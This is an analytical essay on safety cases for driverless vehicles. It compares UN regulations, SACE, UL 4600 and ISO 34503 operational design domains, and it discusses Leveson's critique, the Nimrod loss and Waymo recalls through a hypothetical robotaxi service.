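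Evidence about driving must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. UN News reports in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* that the manufacturer must also show that its test environments are credible. This requirement matters most for simulation, because a vehicle could perform very well in a simulator where pedestrians are always careful, and an authority would learn very little from those results about how it drives on real roads.

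Under the UN Regulation, a national type approval authority reviews the case and can run tests to confirm the manufacturer's results. The GTR has no common approval system, so national law determines who assesses the case. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each party to the 1998 treaty is expected to begin incorporating some or all of a GTR, but may notify the forum that it cannot. The vote therefore does not by itself oblige an American company to submit a safety case. NHTSA has since begun to revise its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. China's representative said in January that the country's own regulation would build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions.

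The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the June vote.

The document that interprets both instruments will probably come later still. It presents the regulatory text with explanations and examples, and adds no new obligations. According to the session reports with UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum's working party on automated vehicles forwarded a revised version in September 2026 for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027. Authorities could therefore receive their first applications about two months before they have agreed guidance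 on how to read them.

### The three forms and the four questions

Each form of prescription answers some of the four TIGARS questions and leaves others to the applicant. Interdependencies belong to the question about how much trust the system needs, but the table gives them a separate row at the end:

| Question | SACE with AMLAS | UL 4600 | UN rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the system, and where will it operate? | Answered in most detail. The applicant defines capabilities, domain and scenarios, and justifies the level of detail. | Prompts list what to consider. The applicant supplies the description. | The applicant must describe the system and its ODD. |
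| How much trust does it need? | Not answered. SACE takes a definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. | Left to the applicant, who must state and defend criteria. | Answered in general terms by the human-driver benchmark. The applicant explains how it applies the benchmark. |
| Is it trustworthy enough for initial deployment? | Answered by activities, arguments and verification evidence, measured against the given definition. | The applicant argues the case, and an independent assessor checks conformity. | The applicant argues the case with three kinds of testing, and an authority or other assessor reviews it. |
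| Will it stay trustworthy? | Mostly left out. The top claim covers the whole life, but the activities end at deployment. | Prompts cover maintenance, later changes and safety indicators. | The manufacturer must manage safety, monitor the vehicles and report on them after approval. |
| Interdependencies (part of the question about trust) | In interactions with other road users and in common-cause failures within one system. Groups of systems that work together are out of scope. | In prompts about networks, data and dependability. | Mainly in proposed amendments about remote support and failures across a fleet. |

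All three are weakest on the last row. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures to the UN rules, and Britain raised possible requirements for what a vehicle does when it expects remote support and gets none, according to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs. These proposals suggest that the adopted text does not deal adequately with either matter. The Commission also wants to divide responsibilities between manufacturers and operators. At present, the UN safety case is the manufacturer's, so it could easily leave out the taxi company's control room and its dependence on one mobile network, unless the company builds its own vehicles.

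### Comparability and box-ticking

If two companies apply to run driverless taxis in the same city and each organises its case differently, the official must learn both arguments before she can compare them. With a prescribed list, she can put their answers about pedestrian crossings side by side. Countries have a similar interest in common requirements. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at WMG, said in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) that uniform requirements would help prevent the fragmented approaches that have caused developers confusion and extra work.

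Shared headings do not guarantee comparable answers, though. Proposed guidance on the human-driver benchmark allows manufacturers to use different approaches, without presuming that any is better. One company could compare its taxis with local drivers' records, and another could define good driving behaviour and test for it. Both might claim to meet the benchmark, and the official would have no simple way to tell which taxi was safer.

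A stronger reason for prescription is that people can criticise a published list before anyone relies on it. In May 2026, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the UN definition of "other road user". The experts replied that an annex to the draft already described animal behaviours as specifically as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects. They agreed to look at the proposal again in July, according to session reports with UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Sentient Futures, an outsider, was able to read the list and object to an omission, which it could not have done with a confidential safety case.

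Lists also help newcomers to safety engineering. A team that has never written a safety case can learn from the SACE patterns what an argument about hazards should contain. Paterson and colleagues say that reusing arguments saves effort and spreads good practice, but they warn that reuse can be dangerous when the argument does not suit the new system. A pattern reduces this danger by leaving blanks for the details of each application, though an inexperienced team can still fill them with text that only sounds right.

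Critics of prescription say that it invites box-ticking, where the company produces a document for every heading and nobody asks whether the documents are any good. The drafting of the UN guidance gives this worry some support. One proposal would replace a reference to "effective communication channels" about safety with a reference to "the existence of communication channels". Another would remove a sentence about actively developing staff competence through structured training and focus instead on whether training plans exist and are kept up to date. The stated aim was to streamline the text, and the guidance cannot change the regulation. But an auditor who followed the new wording could approve a communication channel without checking that it works.

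Defenders can reply that prescribing a topic is different from prescribing the answer. A company that writes "not a problem" under a mandatory UL 4600 prompt has mentioned the topic without arguing anything, and a competent assessor should reject the case. The York patterns are even harder to fill in mechanically because they require separate arguments for trusting the list of hazards and the test evidence. An applicant can also write an empty case without a list of required topics, and the emptiness may then be harder to see.

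I find this reply persuasive as long as the assessor has the skill and the authority to reject weak answers.

A British paper from October 2026 found that some requirements in UN Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. An assessor can therefore have no instructions for judging what a manufacturer says about a required topic.

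Prescribed contents also reflect the technology their writers had in mind. In another October paper, Japan proposed examining how the UN rules apply to end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task from perception to decision. It is hard to see how such systems reach decisions, so investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. These systems would also fit SACE awkwardly, because its middle stages divide safety requirements among the parts of a design. A taxi company with an end-to-end system could describe its streets and hazards as thoroughly as any competitor but would have very little to write for stages 4 to 6.

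## The view that a written case can mislead

Some safety engineers think that writing a case can make people worse at finding out whether a system is safe. The four questions and the prescribed lists are both based on the assumption that it helps. The best known of these critics is Nancy Leveson, who works on system safety at MIT. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) reserves the term "safety case" for an argument for why a system is safe. She thinks asking people to write such an argument misleads them.

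### Looking for support and finding it

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to overlook the rest. Suppose the taxi company gives two teams the same logs, and asks one to show that its taxis are safe at crossings and the other to work out how a taxi could hit somebody there. The first team will probably count the encounters in which the car gave way. The second will look for those in which it braked late, and ask what would have happened on a wet road. Even if everyone on the first team is honest and careful, the company could collect 30,000 pieces of supporting evidence without learning of the danger.

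The bias can also affect the official who receives the case, who starts from the company's list of hazards and its way of dividing up the problem. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at York, summarised this part of Leveson's argument on an engineers' mailing list in 2014: the regulator adopts the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when it should act as their adversary. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, saying researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of this bias.

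Leveson's other objection is to the analysis behind the argument. Leveson and Thomas (2023) argue in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems* that most software-related accidents happen because the requirements are wrong, while the components do exactly what those requirements specify. A case could therefore trace every requirement to a passed test and still omit the danger. Leveson and Thomas are also scathing about standards that include the question "are the requirements complete?" but no way to answer it. That criticism applies to some of the completeness claims in the York patterns. Leveson and Thomas's own hazard analysis method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), covers unsafe control of a system and its parts as well as broken components.

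Leveson does not reject all documents. In 2014 she wrote that by "safety case" she does not mean a final report on work done under prescriptive rules. Until something better exists, she would rather use an approach like that of MIL-STD-882, an American military standard that requires a set of tasks, including hazard analysis, and a plan for carrying them out. She admits this approach is imperfect, but she thinks it is worse to switch to a goal-based one before engineers have methods to determine whether a design will achieve the goals.

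### The Nimrod safety case

The sceptics' main example is Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the independent inquiry, explained in a speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), examined the aircraft's safety case at length.

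The case was retrospective, since the Nimrod had already been flying for about 30 years. The Review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reprints in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, divides the work into three phases. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages that the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes.

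The Nimrod safety case missed serious fire risks from a hot-air duct and from a modification that let the aircraft refuel in the air. The design flaws that created these risks had been dormant for years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* recounts a warning in 2004, when a duct ruptured while the case was being prepared.

The Review explains why nobody stopped the case much as Leveson would. The people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for so long, so they were documenting a conclusion they had already reached. The ministry then accepted BAE Systems' work with little challenge. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the Review's remark that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions". The Review held BAE Systems substantially responsible for the failure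 and QinetiQ partly responsible.

Nimrod is weaker evidence against safety cases than some sceptics say. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* reports that the inquiry named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. But the inquiry's executive summary says that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases, and Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* explains that he proposed calling them "Risk Cases" and making them succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his complaint that people had forgotten that safety cases are about "managing risk, not assuming safety".

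The Nimrod safety case was arguably worse than none, because four years of paperwork looked like careful work. A ministry without a safety case would at least have known that nobody had done the analysis. *Probative Blindness* describes a class of safety activities that neither reduce the risk nor give anyone a more accurate understanding of it.

### Whether cases improve decisions

One bad case cannot show how often cases mislead, and there is little wider evidence. Leveson claimed in her 2011 paper that some industries that adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replied that she gave no source for this and that published North Sea data do not support it. He had regulated the North Sea industry after Piper Alpha and helped to develop its safety case regime, so he was defending his own work.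 The figures he cites also start in the late 1990s, several years after the regime began, so they do not allow a before-and-after comparison.

Wilkinson agrees with Leveson that there have been few rigorous studies of safety cases. Major accidents are rare, and a country that introduces safety cases after a disaster usually changes much else at the same time. He recommends a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the idea that the British regulations improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, sometimes because a company had never before examined its operations so systematically. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned the cost. But Vectra reviewed *perceived* benefits, and people who have spent years on safety cases may not be the best judges of whether the effort was worthwhile.

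The NASA-sponsored review by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill does not settle the matter either. Habli and colleagues cite Rinehart's 2017 report for the many benefits that proponents claim, but those claims still need testing. Habli and colleagues support safety cases but consider confirmation bias a credible objection.

The evidence is more detailed on the narrower question of whether anyone can calculate how much confidence a case deserves. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a study for NASA, examined twelve techniques. In most of them, an analyst rates the evidence and then combines the ratings mathematically into a confidence figure for the case's top claim. Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then changed the inputs to see whether the answer stayed plausible.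 They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve. They had no worked example for two of the others, and the example for the third was unsuitable.

A common fault was that the calculation hid missing or contrary evidence. Suppose the taxi company lists 21 hazards, rates the evidence on each from 1 to 5, and takes the average (one of the techniques uses a weighted average). If 20 hazards score 5 and the last scores 1 because the taxi failed to stop in a test, the average is 4.8. A manager who saw only that average might approve the service, unaware of a failed test that an engineer would investigate.

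Only two of the twelve techniques came with any empirical assessment:

| Study | Design | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyra and Górski | 31 master's students, in three groups, judged the strength of example arguments. | When a student repeated a judgement, the typical difference was 0.62 to 1.03 categories on a five-point scale. The technique differed from the students by 0.66 to 1.10. | The same data set the technique's parameters and tested it, and students may judge differently from professionals. |
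| Nair and colleagues | 21 safety experts watched a presentation and answered a survey. | 13 agreed that the technique would make assessments of evidence more accurate, and 8 were neutral. | The experts gave opinions. Nobody measured accuracy. |

Neither of the two studies, nor the Vectra review, compared decisions made using a case with those made without one. A direct test would give one group of assessors a finished case for a system with known flaws, give another group the raw test results and analyses, and count the flaws each group found. The sceptics currently have a plausible mechanism and a grave example, while the supporters have testimony, so I don't think either side can claim that the evidence supports it.

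### Writing the doubts into the case

Supporters of assurance cases have tried to answer the sceptics by changing what goes into a case. The main device is the defeater, a stated doubt about a claim, an argument step or a piece of evidence, which the writer must either refute or accept as remaining risk. In the taxi case, a critic could say that:

- taxis do fail to give way when low sun shines into the camera (a doubt about the claim);
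- the logs omit encounters in which the safety driver braked (a doubt about the evidence);
- good behaviour in summer does not imply good behaviour in November (a doubt about the argument step).

Each doubt calls for different work. The company might answer the first with tests at sunset, the second with an audit of the logs, and the third with winter trials or a narrower claim.

Eliminative argumentation, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, builds the whole case by eliminating reasons to doubt each claim. Another thousand uneventful trips therefore add no confidence unless they rule out one of those reasons. The method is only as good as the list of doubts, however, and a company could list just the ones that are easy to eliminate.

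When one team argues that a system is safe, a second team can write a counter-case, which uses its own claims and evidence to argue that the system is not safe. Squair (2014), an engineer who took part in the same mailing-list debate, said he would have more faith in a case that argued why the system was *unsafe*. He would treat "the system is safe" as a scientific hypothesis, to be challenged by independent methods before it is accepted. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise describe the assurance case as a tool for wider challenge.

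Their method, Assurance 2.0, also borrows a measure of how strongly a piece of evidence favours a claim over its opposite. The philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed it in 1952. If $C$ is the claim and $E$ the evidence, the measure is

$$\frac{P(E \mid C) - P(E \mid \text{not } C)}{P(E \mid C) + P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

Here $P(E \mid C)$ is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $P(E \mid \text{not } C)$ is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The result runs from −1, when the evidence refutes the claim, to 1, when the evidence could not have occurred if the claim were false. A result of 0 means the evidence neither supports nor undermines the claim.

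Suppose a safe taxi passes a test suite 99% of the time and an unsafe one passes 80% of the time. As evidence of safety, a pass scores (0.99 − 0.80) / (0.99 + 0.80), or about 0.11. If the unsafe taxi passes only 10% of the time, a pass scores about 0.82. Safe taxis pass equally often in both examples, but a pass is much better evidence in the second because unsafe taxis usually fail.

This is different from asking how confident people are after the test. If the company starts out 95% sure that its taxi is safe, passing the weak suite raises that to about 96%, and passing the strong one raises it to 99.5%. Both figures look good in a report, but with the weak suite, nearly all the confidence was there before the test. Much the same was true of the people who thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway".

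The measure can also show how much a doubt matters. Suppose "safe" means that a taxi fails at one crossing encounter in a million. A safe taxi then has a 97% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a failure, while a taxi with an unacceptable failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 5% chance, so a clean run scores 0.90. But if the logs leave out most of the occasions when the safety driver braked, even an unsafe taxi might produce a clean log 90% of the time. The score then falls to 0.04, and the evidence loses nearly all its value.

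Somebody still has to estimate how often an unsafe system would pass, and a system can be unsafe in many ways. A test suite that detects late braking well may give the official no information about whether doors open into cyclists. Graydon and Holloway's warning about analysts' choice of inputs also applies, so the measure is more useful for comparing tests than for setting an approval threshold.

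### What the sceptics would still want

At a minimum, the case should therefore list the doubts people raised, who raised them, and how the company refuted each one or why it accepted the remaining risk. If a case for a new kind of driverless taxi contains no unresolved doubts, the official should be suspicious.

The case should also include evidence of independent review. Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which shows that naming a reviewer is not enough. The case should record what the reviewers examined, what they challenged and what changed as a result. It would help if they listed the hazards themselves before reading the company's list. Wilkinson argues that rigorous challenge by a capable regulator is the main protection against confirmation bias, and he thinks Leveson paid it too little attention. Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist at Bielefeld, asked in the 2014 debate why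 civil aviation assessors do not suffer badly from the bias if it is such a big problem. The question is fair, but aviation assessors also work within a process that is prescriptive in practice, which Leveson favours.

I doubt that these additions would satisfy Leveson. In the same debate, she described a goal-based standard for air traffic control that a very long list of experts on both sides of the Atlantic had produced and vetted. Her team easily found important cases missing from the supporting analysis, and she thought its probabilities, particularly for human behaviour, had been "pulled from thin air". She concluded that review cannot solve the problem when the methods of analysis are inadequate. Defeaters have the same limitation, because people can only write down doubts they have thought of.

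Leveson might be happier with a case that rested on the kind of hazard analysis she recommends. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest using one such method, STPA, to derive the requirements of a mobility service, so the two sides disagree less about method than about documents. They would still disagree about timing. Leveson and Thomas insist that arguing for the safety of a finished design cannot make it safe, so the taxi company would have to do the analysis while it could still change the car.

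## How widely the system and its environment must be described

Any hazard analysis, including STPA, starts from a description of the system and its surroundings. If the taxi company describes only a car on a street, its engineers will look for ways the car can hurt somebody and may never examine the control room. Engineers disagree about how much the description must include. On the narrow view, the company should assure the vehicle inside its operational design domain (ODD). On the wide view, it should assure the whole service, including the cars, staff, networks, passengers and bystanders.

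The narrow view has the better tools, because standards bodies have spent years working out how to write an ODD down.

### Writing down a domain

ISO (2023) gives a common vocabulary and format in the standard ISO 34503, which builds on a British specification called PAS 1883. The British document has since become a guide to using the international one, as BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) explains. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, the original PAS 1883, sorted operating conditions into three classes, which ISO kept:

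| Class | What it covers | Examples of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things that stay put: zones, road types, lanes, signs, surfaces, junctions, tunnels, road works | Lanes at least 3.7 m wide; no cobblestones |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, fog and smoke, light, and connectivity | Rain up to 10 mm per hour; wind up to 15 m/s |
| Dynamic elements | Other traffic, including pedestrians, animals and parked cars, and the vehicle's own speed | At most 40 mph when it is raining |

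The writer can allow a condition, exclude it, or make it depend on others. Khastgir describes dependent conditions in sentences instead of a checklist. For example, a domain might allow motorways except in rain.

Under PAS 1883, a company that uses a general term commits to handling everything the term covers, including conditions the company does not list. If the taxi company writes only "rain", it has promised to cope with anything from drizzle to a cloudburst of more than 100 mm per hour.

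Limits also need measurable values. Khastgir suggests calling rain heavy between 7.6 and 50 mm per hour, but a figure like this means little until the company adds where the rain falls and over what period. A gauge may record a modest average for a minute while a much heavier burst hits a taxi two streets away. People usually express fog as visibility, which describes what a human eye can see, but a sensor that works at another wavelength may do better or worse.

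ISO distinguishes the ODD, a specification of the vehicle, from the *target operational domain*, the real place where somebody wants to use it. The taxis' target domain is the inner districts, with all the weather, road works and street parties that occur there. ISO concedes that in practice no ODD will cover everything in the target domain, so the vehicle needs a clear boundary and a way to fall back safely when it reaches it. PAS 1883 requires the vehicle to monitor conditions while it drives, though a safety operator or dispatcher may do this during trials. If a condition is about to go out of range, the vehicle can switch to a reduced mode, perhaps by slowing down, or bring itself to a minimal risk condition.

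ISO 34503 does not cover the requirements for this monitoring, so the safety case must. A taxi can detect a wet windscreen much more easily than a flooded street around the next corner.

Combinations of attribute values are a bigger problem. Suppose an ODD has 20 attributes and each can take four values. There are 190 pairs of attributes, which give 190 × 16 = 3,040 combinations of two values, and the company could test all of those. It could probably simulate all 72,960 combinations of three. But there are $4^{20}$ complete combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, and nobody can test even a small fraction of them. Most would be harmless or would never occur, but the list does not show which. The list also omits events, which ISO leaves to scenarios.

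### A specification for the taxis

Written out in the style of PAS 1883, with invented figures, the taxi company's short list of conditions might become:

- Allow streets in the inner districts with a speed limit of 50 km/h or less. Exclude tunnels.
- Allow dry and wet surfaces. Exclude ice, snow and flooded streets.
- Allow road works that leave a marked lane at least 3 m wide. Exclude closed streets.
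- Allow rain up to 10 mm per hour, averaged over one minute at the nearest gauge. Above 7.6 mm per hour, drive at 30 km/h or less.
- Allow visibility of 200 m or more. Exclude falling snow.
- Allow daylight, and darkness where the street lights are working.
- Allow pedestrians, cyclists, trams, animals and emergency vehicles.
- Require a mobile data connection to the control room.

This description is more precise than most people's idea of where they can drive safely, but an engineer could read all of it and still miss the following hazards.

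Road works have moved a marked crossing 20 metres along the street, but the taxi's map still shows it in the old place. It has just stopped raining, and low sun is reflecting off the wet road. The taxi meets every condition listed for its operating domain, yet it drives towards someone who is crossing.

A driverless taxi stuck behind a delivery van requests permission from the control room to pass. The operator sees a clear road in an image that is four seconds old and approves the request. The connection is working, so the taxi meets the operating domain's requirement for one even though the image is out of date.

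An autonomous taxi stops legally beside a hole in the pavement. Its passenger, who has poor sight, steps out and falls in. A human driver would probably have warned the passenger.

A better ODD might account for the moved crossing, for instance by including a condition on how recently the company updated its map. A limit on delay would help a little with the stale picture. But no ODD attribute covers whether the operator is tired or has learned to say yes because yes is nearly always right. Khastgir states that the human driver or dispatcher is not part of the ODD. The passenger's fall happens after the driving has finished, so a description of driving conditions doesn't cover it.

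### Three wider descriptions

Bloomfield and Rushby say that drawing the boundary too narrowly is a cause of failure in complex systems. Engineers consider the equipment, or in AI the algorithm, and neglect the people and organisations that use it to deliver the service. Safety guidance often assumes trained operators, while the public will use a system in ways its designers never intended. Infrastructure also matters, as in their example of the 2024 CrowdStrike crash, when a security company's faulty software update disabled computers around the world.

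They add that these mundane risks use up part of a "risk budget". Suppose the city's transport authority will accept at most ten injuries a year from the whole service. If the company expects bad advice from the control room and accidents at the kerb to cause four of them, the driving software may cause only six. A case that covers just the vehicle could allow the software all ten. How widely the system is described therefore affects how safe the driving software has to be.

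MISRA, a consortium best known for its rules on writing car software, has published a model that shows where the vehicle fits into a transport service. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) starts from a claim that everyone has taken all appropriate measures to prevent the service from harming people. It then splits this into claims about:

- the people in the vehicle, who might open a door or enter a destination at a bad moment;
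- the road network and its supporting services, such as signs, traffic lights, weather information and charging points;
- the vehicle itself.

In this model, the ODD is only one piece of context, listed under "intended environments". The writer must also define the intended use, the intended users and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

MISRA acknowledges that all three claims in its model could be true and the service still be unsafe, because one organisation may have relied on a false assumption about another. The taxi company might assume that road crews always put out warning signs, while the crews assume that any vehicle will slow down for a person in a bright jacket. No organisation is responsible for checking such assumptions against each other. MISRA thinks there will probably never be an overall argument for road transport, and that companies will probably not share their assumptions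 because they compete and guard their designs. A taxi operator is better placed than most to check its assumptions, because it employs the control room staff and owns the cars, but it does not own the roads.

The widest description comes from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and other equipment. Glomsrud and Bach (2025), in *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)*, propose mapping everyone who depends on a technology, whom each group has to trust, what it needs from them and what it stands to lose. Their example is an electric passenger ferry, developed in Trondheim, which is meant eventually to run without a crew:

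| Group | Who is in it | What they need | What they risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-hand | Passengers, remote operators, other boats, swimmers, kayakers | Safety, security, comfort, a better way to travel | Injury, death, distress, delay |
| Second-hand | Developers, engineers, suppliers | Passengers who use the ferry as intended; partners who deliver what they promised | Liability |
| Third-hand | Investors, regulators, insurers | Suitable rules, accurate costs and benefits, compliant manufacturers | Money and reputation |

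The method is most convincing when one concern leads to another. Potential passengers in an earlier study worried that an unmanned ferry would have nobody in authority on board. This led to proposals for cameras and a way to call an operator on shore. The cameras then raised questions about privacy, and the whole arrangement needed protection from cyberattack. Nobody would have reached these subjects from a list of wave heights and wind speeds. For the taxis, the equivalent hazard is a passenger feeling threatened by a stranger sharing the ride, which can happen even if the car drives perfectly.

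But there is little evidence that this approach improves deployment. In a longer version of the paper, Glomsrud and Bach (2023), who work for a company that provides assurance, compare two imaginary ferries. The one that everybody helped to plan succeeds, while the one that a few technical people developed alone meets distrust. The approach also covers "all living creatures" in the ecosystem and has no rule for when to stop, whereas MISRA's model stops at physical harm to people.

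### An aircraft and a robotaxi fleet

The Boeing 737 MAX, whose engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor, seems at first to support a broad description of the system and its environment. An ODD in the style of the road standards would have listed runways, altitudes and weather, but it would not have revealed that hazard. ISO 34503 covers conditions inside the vehicle only in a non-binding annex.

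But a map of stakeholders would probably not have revealed the problem either. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the environment of a flight system such as an autopilot as including its sensors, and how and how often they fail. Engineers who treated the automatic nose-down function as the system and the sensor as part of its environment would have had an obvious place to record what happens when the reading is wrong. They could then have checked the answer against a requirement that Bloomfield and Rushby cite as typical for civil aircraft, that no single fault may lead to catastrophe. This example therefore supports describing the immediate surroundings of each critical function in detail. It provides much less evidence about whether to include passengers and insurers.

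The recall of 3,871 robotaxis in June 2026 is harder to sort. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, told its regulator that its cars might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. The account it filed, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers two groups of events:

| | Phoenix, 11 and 19 April | San Francisco Bay Area, 18 May |
|---|---|---|
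| Cars | Six events | Seven cars |
| What they did | Drove past signs closing the ramps and into construction zones planned in advance | Drove between the cones that closed off a lane, and into the works |
| Cause given | Did not recognise the closure signs | Gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both |

After each group of events, Waymo restricted freeway driving. It started updating the software on 16 June and began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

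The recall report contains no ODD. The closest it comes is a statement that the recalled cars were "capable of driverless freeway operation", which doesn't specify whether Waymo counted construction zones as part of the domain. If it did, the cars drove badly under conditions they were designed for, and if it didn't, they left their domain without detecting that they had. A public record of a safety defect ought to make clear which of these happened.

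A longer list of conditions would not have been enough, because including road works in the specification does not help a car recognise a row of cones. PAS 1883 has listed road works, cones and temporary signs since 2020, so any company that followed it would have had to consider them.

The Phoenix events are the best support for the wide view. Somebody had planned those closures, so a description of the service could have included the road authority, its schedule of works and the staff who put closures into the map. Part of Waymo's fix for the driving fault was also outside the car. Besides introducing new software, it changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better and to let remote staff do more for a car that had entered one.

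The Bay Area events do not fit either view as neatly. A car that gives too much priority to one hazard and drives into another has a conflict between two of its own rules. To find that conflict in advance, engineers have to examine how the car weighs one danger against another, and they could describe the whole city without doing so.

### What a boundary is good for

Defenders of the narrow view can point out that somebody has to test the claim. A test could show that "when rain at the gauge exceeds 10 mm per hour, every taxi leaves service within five minutes" is false, but nobody can say what would count as a fair test of "the service is good for the city". ISO requires an ODD to be testable, and uses it to sort test scenarios into those inside the domain, those outside it and those at the boundary. The company can then compare its tests with the domain to see which parts it has missed,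 which it could not do if the domain had no boundary.

A stated boundary also gives the company limits it can tighten quickly. In May 2026 Waymo filed another recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), because on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross. Flooded roads are on Khastgir's list, so this is another hazard that naming did not prevent. But Waymo did not have to wait for a permanent repair to tighten its weather limits and update its maps, and it had done both on all the affected cars by 20 April, as NHTSA (2026) noted in the letter acknowledging the recall.

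Responsibility is another reason to limit what the case must guarantee. The taxi company can change its car but not how the city digs up pavements, so it could not honestly sign a case that guaranteed everything the service interacts with.

These are good reasons for keeping *claims* narrow, but they are not reasons for keeping the *description* narrow. The company can look widely for hazards and then write a bounded claim for each one, with a stated way of finding out if it is false:

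| Hazard | Bounded claim | How the company would find out that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The moved crossing | The map shows every planned change to a crossing before the work begins. | Taxis report each crossing that differs from the map. |
| The stale picture | Operators never see an image more than one second old without a warning. | The system logs the age of every image. |
| The trench | Taxis do not set passengers down within 5 m of an open excavation. | Staff check a sample of stops each week, and passengers can report a bad one. |

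The claim about crossings depends on the city giving notice of work, because the company cannot map work that nobody has announced. The case should state this assumption and name the person at the city who has agreed to send the notices. MISRA doubts that competing companies will share such assumptions, but a city can require them to before it grants a licence.

### Signs that a description is wide enough

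Nobody can prove that a description is complete, but a company can offer better evidence than its own assurance that it thought of everything. One useful test adapts a method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Two teams list hazards independently. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and the other finds 30, with 24 in common. The second team has found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it also found 60% of all hazards, the total is 30 / 0.6 = 50. Together the teams have found 46, so about four are missing. If they had only 10 in common, the same calculation would give a total of 120, and the teams would have found 60, or half.

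The estimate is too optimistic when the teams think alike. Two groups of software engineers may both miss the trench and take the overlap between their answers as a sign that they missed little. At least one team should therefore include people who know the service from outside the car, such as a road worker, a firefighter, a control room operator and a blind passenger. The Trondheim study suggests that such people raise different concerns from the engineers.

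Trial operation gives a second estimate. The company can sort every call to the control room by the kind of problem that caused it, and count the kinds that have come up exactly once. Dividing that count by the total number of calls gives the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical estimate of the chance that the next call will be of a kind not seen before. If 30 kinds have come up once in 2,000 calls, the chance is about 1.5%. At 40 calls a day, the control room would get a new kind of problem about four times a week. The authority might reasonably ask the company to keep its safety drivers until that figure falls.

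This works only for problems that lead to a call, and a taxi may drive into a closed lane without ever calling for help. The company would need to review near misses, complaints and police reports in the same way, checking whether its description already covered each event. It should do the same with other companies' recalls. Any firm that left planned closures out of an assurance case for freeway driving written after June 2026 would have trouble justifying the omission.

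Rare and severe events will hardly show up in a trial. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest borrowing a method from nuclear engineers, who choose justified worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami, and design for everything up to them. The taxi company might choose the heaviest cloudburst on record, the crowd leaving a cup final and the sudden closure of the main bridge. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that it is hard to judge which events are credible, and that for AI it may be difficult to list enough kinds of event. But a published list of worst cases is easier to check than a general promise of completeness, because a bus driver with twenty years in the district can read it and say what is missing.

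## How much trust is needed and who decides

A list of worst cases covers the extremes that the taxi service must withstand, but not how often it may fail on an ordinary day or how sure the city's transport authority must be before approving it. Bloomfield and Rushby treat these as two judgements that every assurance case should deliver: how safe the system is, and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. Engineers judge safety through reliability analysis and often express it as a rate, such as one failure in 10,000 encounters. The judgement about confidence depends more on expert opinion. Someone who makes many claims with 95% confidence should expect about one in twenty of them to be wrong.

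People easily confuse a claimed failure rate with the confidence in that claim. Suppose the taxi company claims at most one failure in 20,000 encounters and is 90% sure of it, while a competitor claims at most one in 10,000 and is 99.9% sure. An official who saw only the rates would prefer the taxi company, even though there is a 10% chance that its true rate is worse than it claims, and the claim doesn't limit how much worse.

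### What doubt does to a claim

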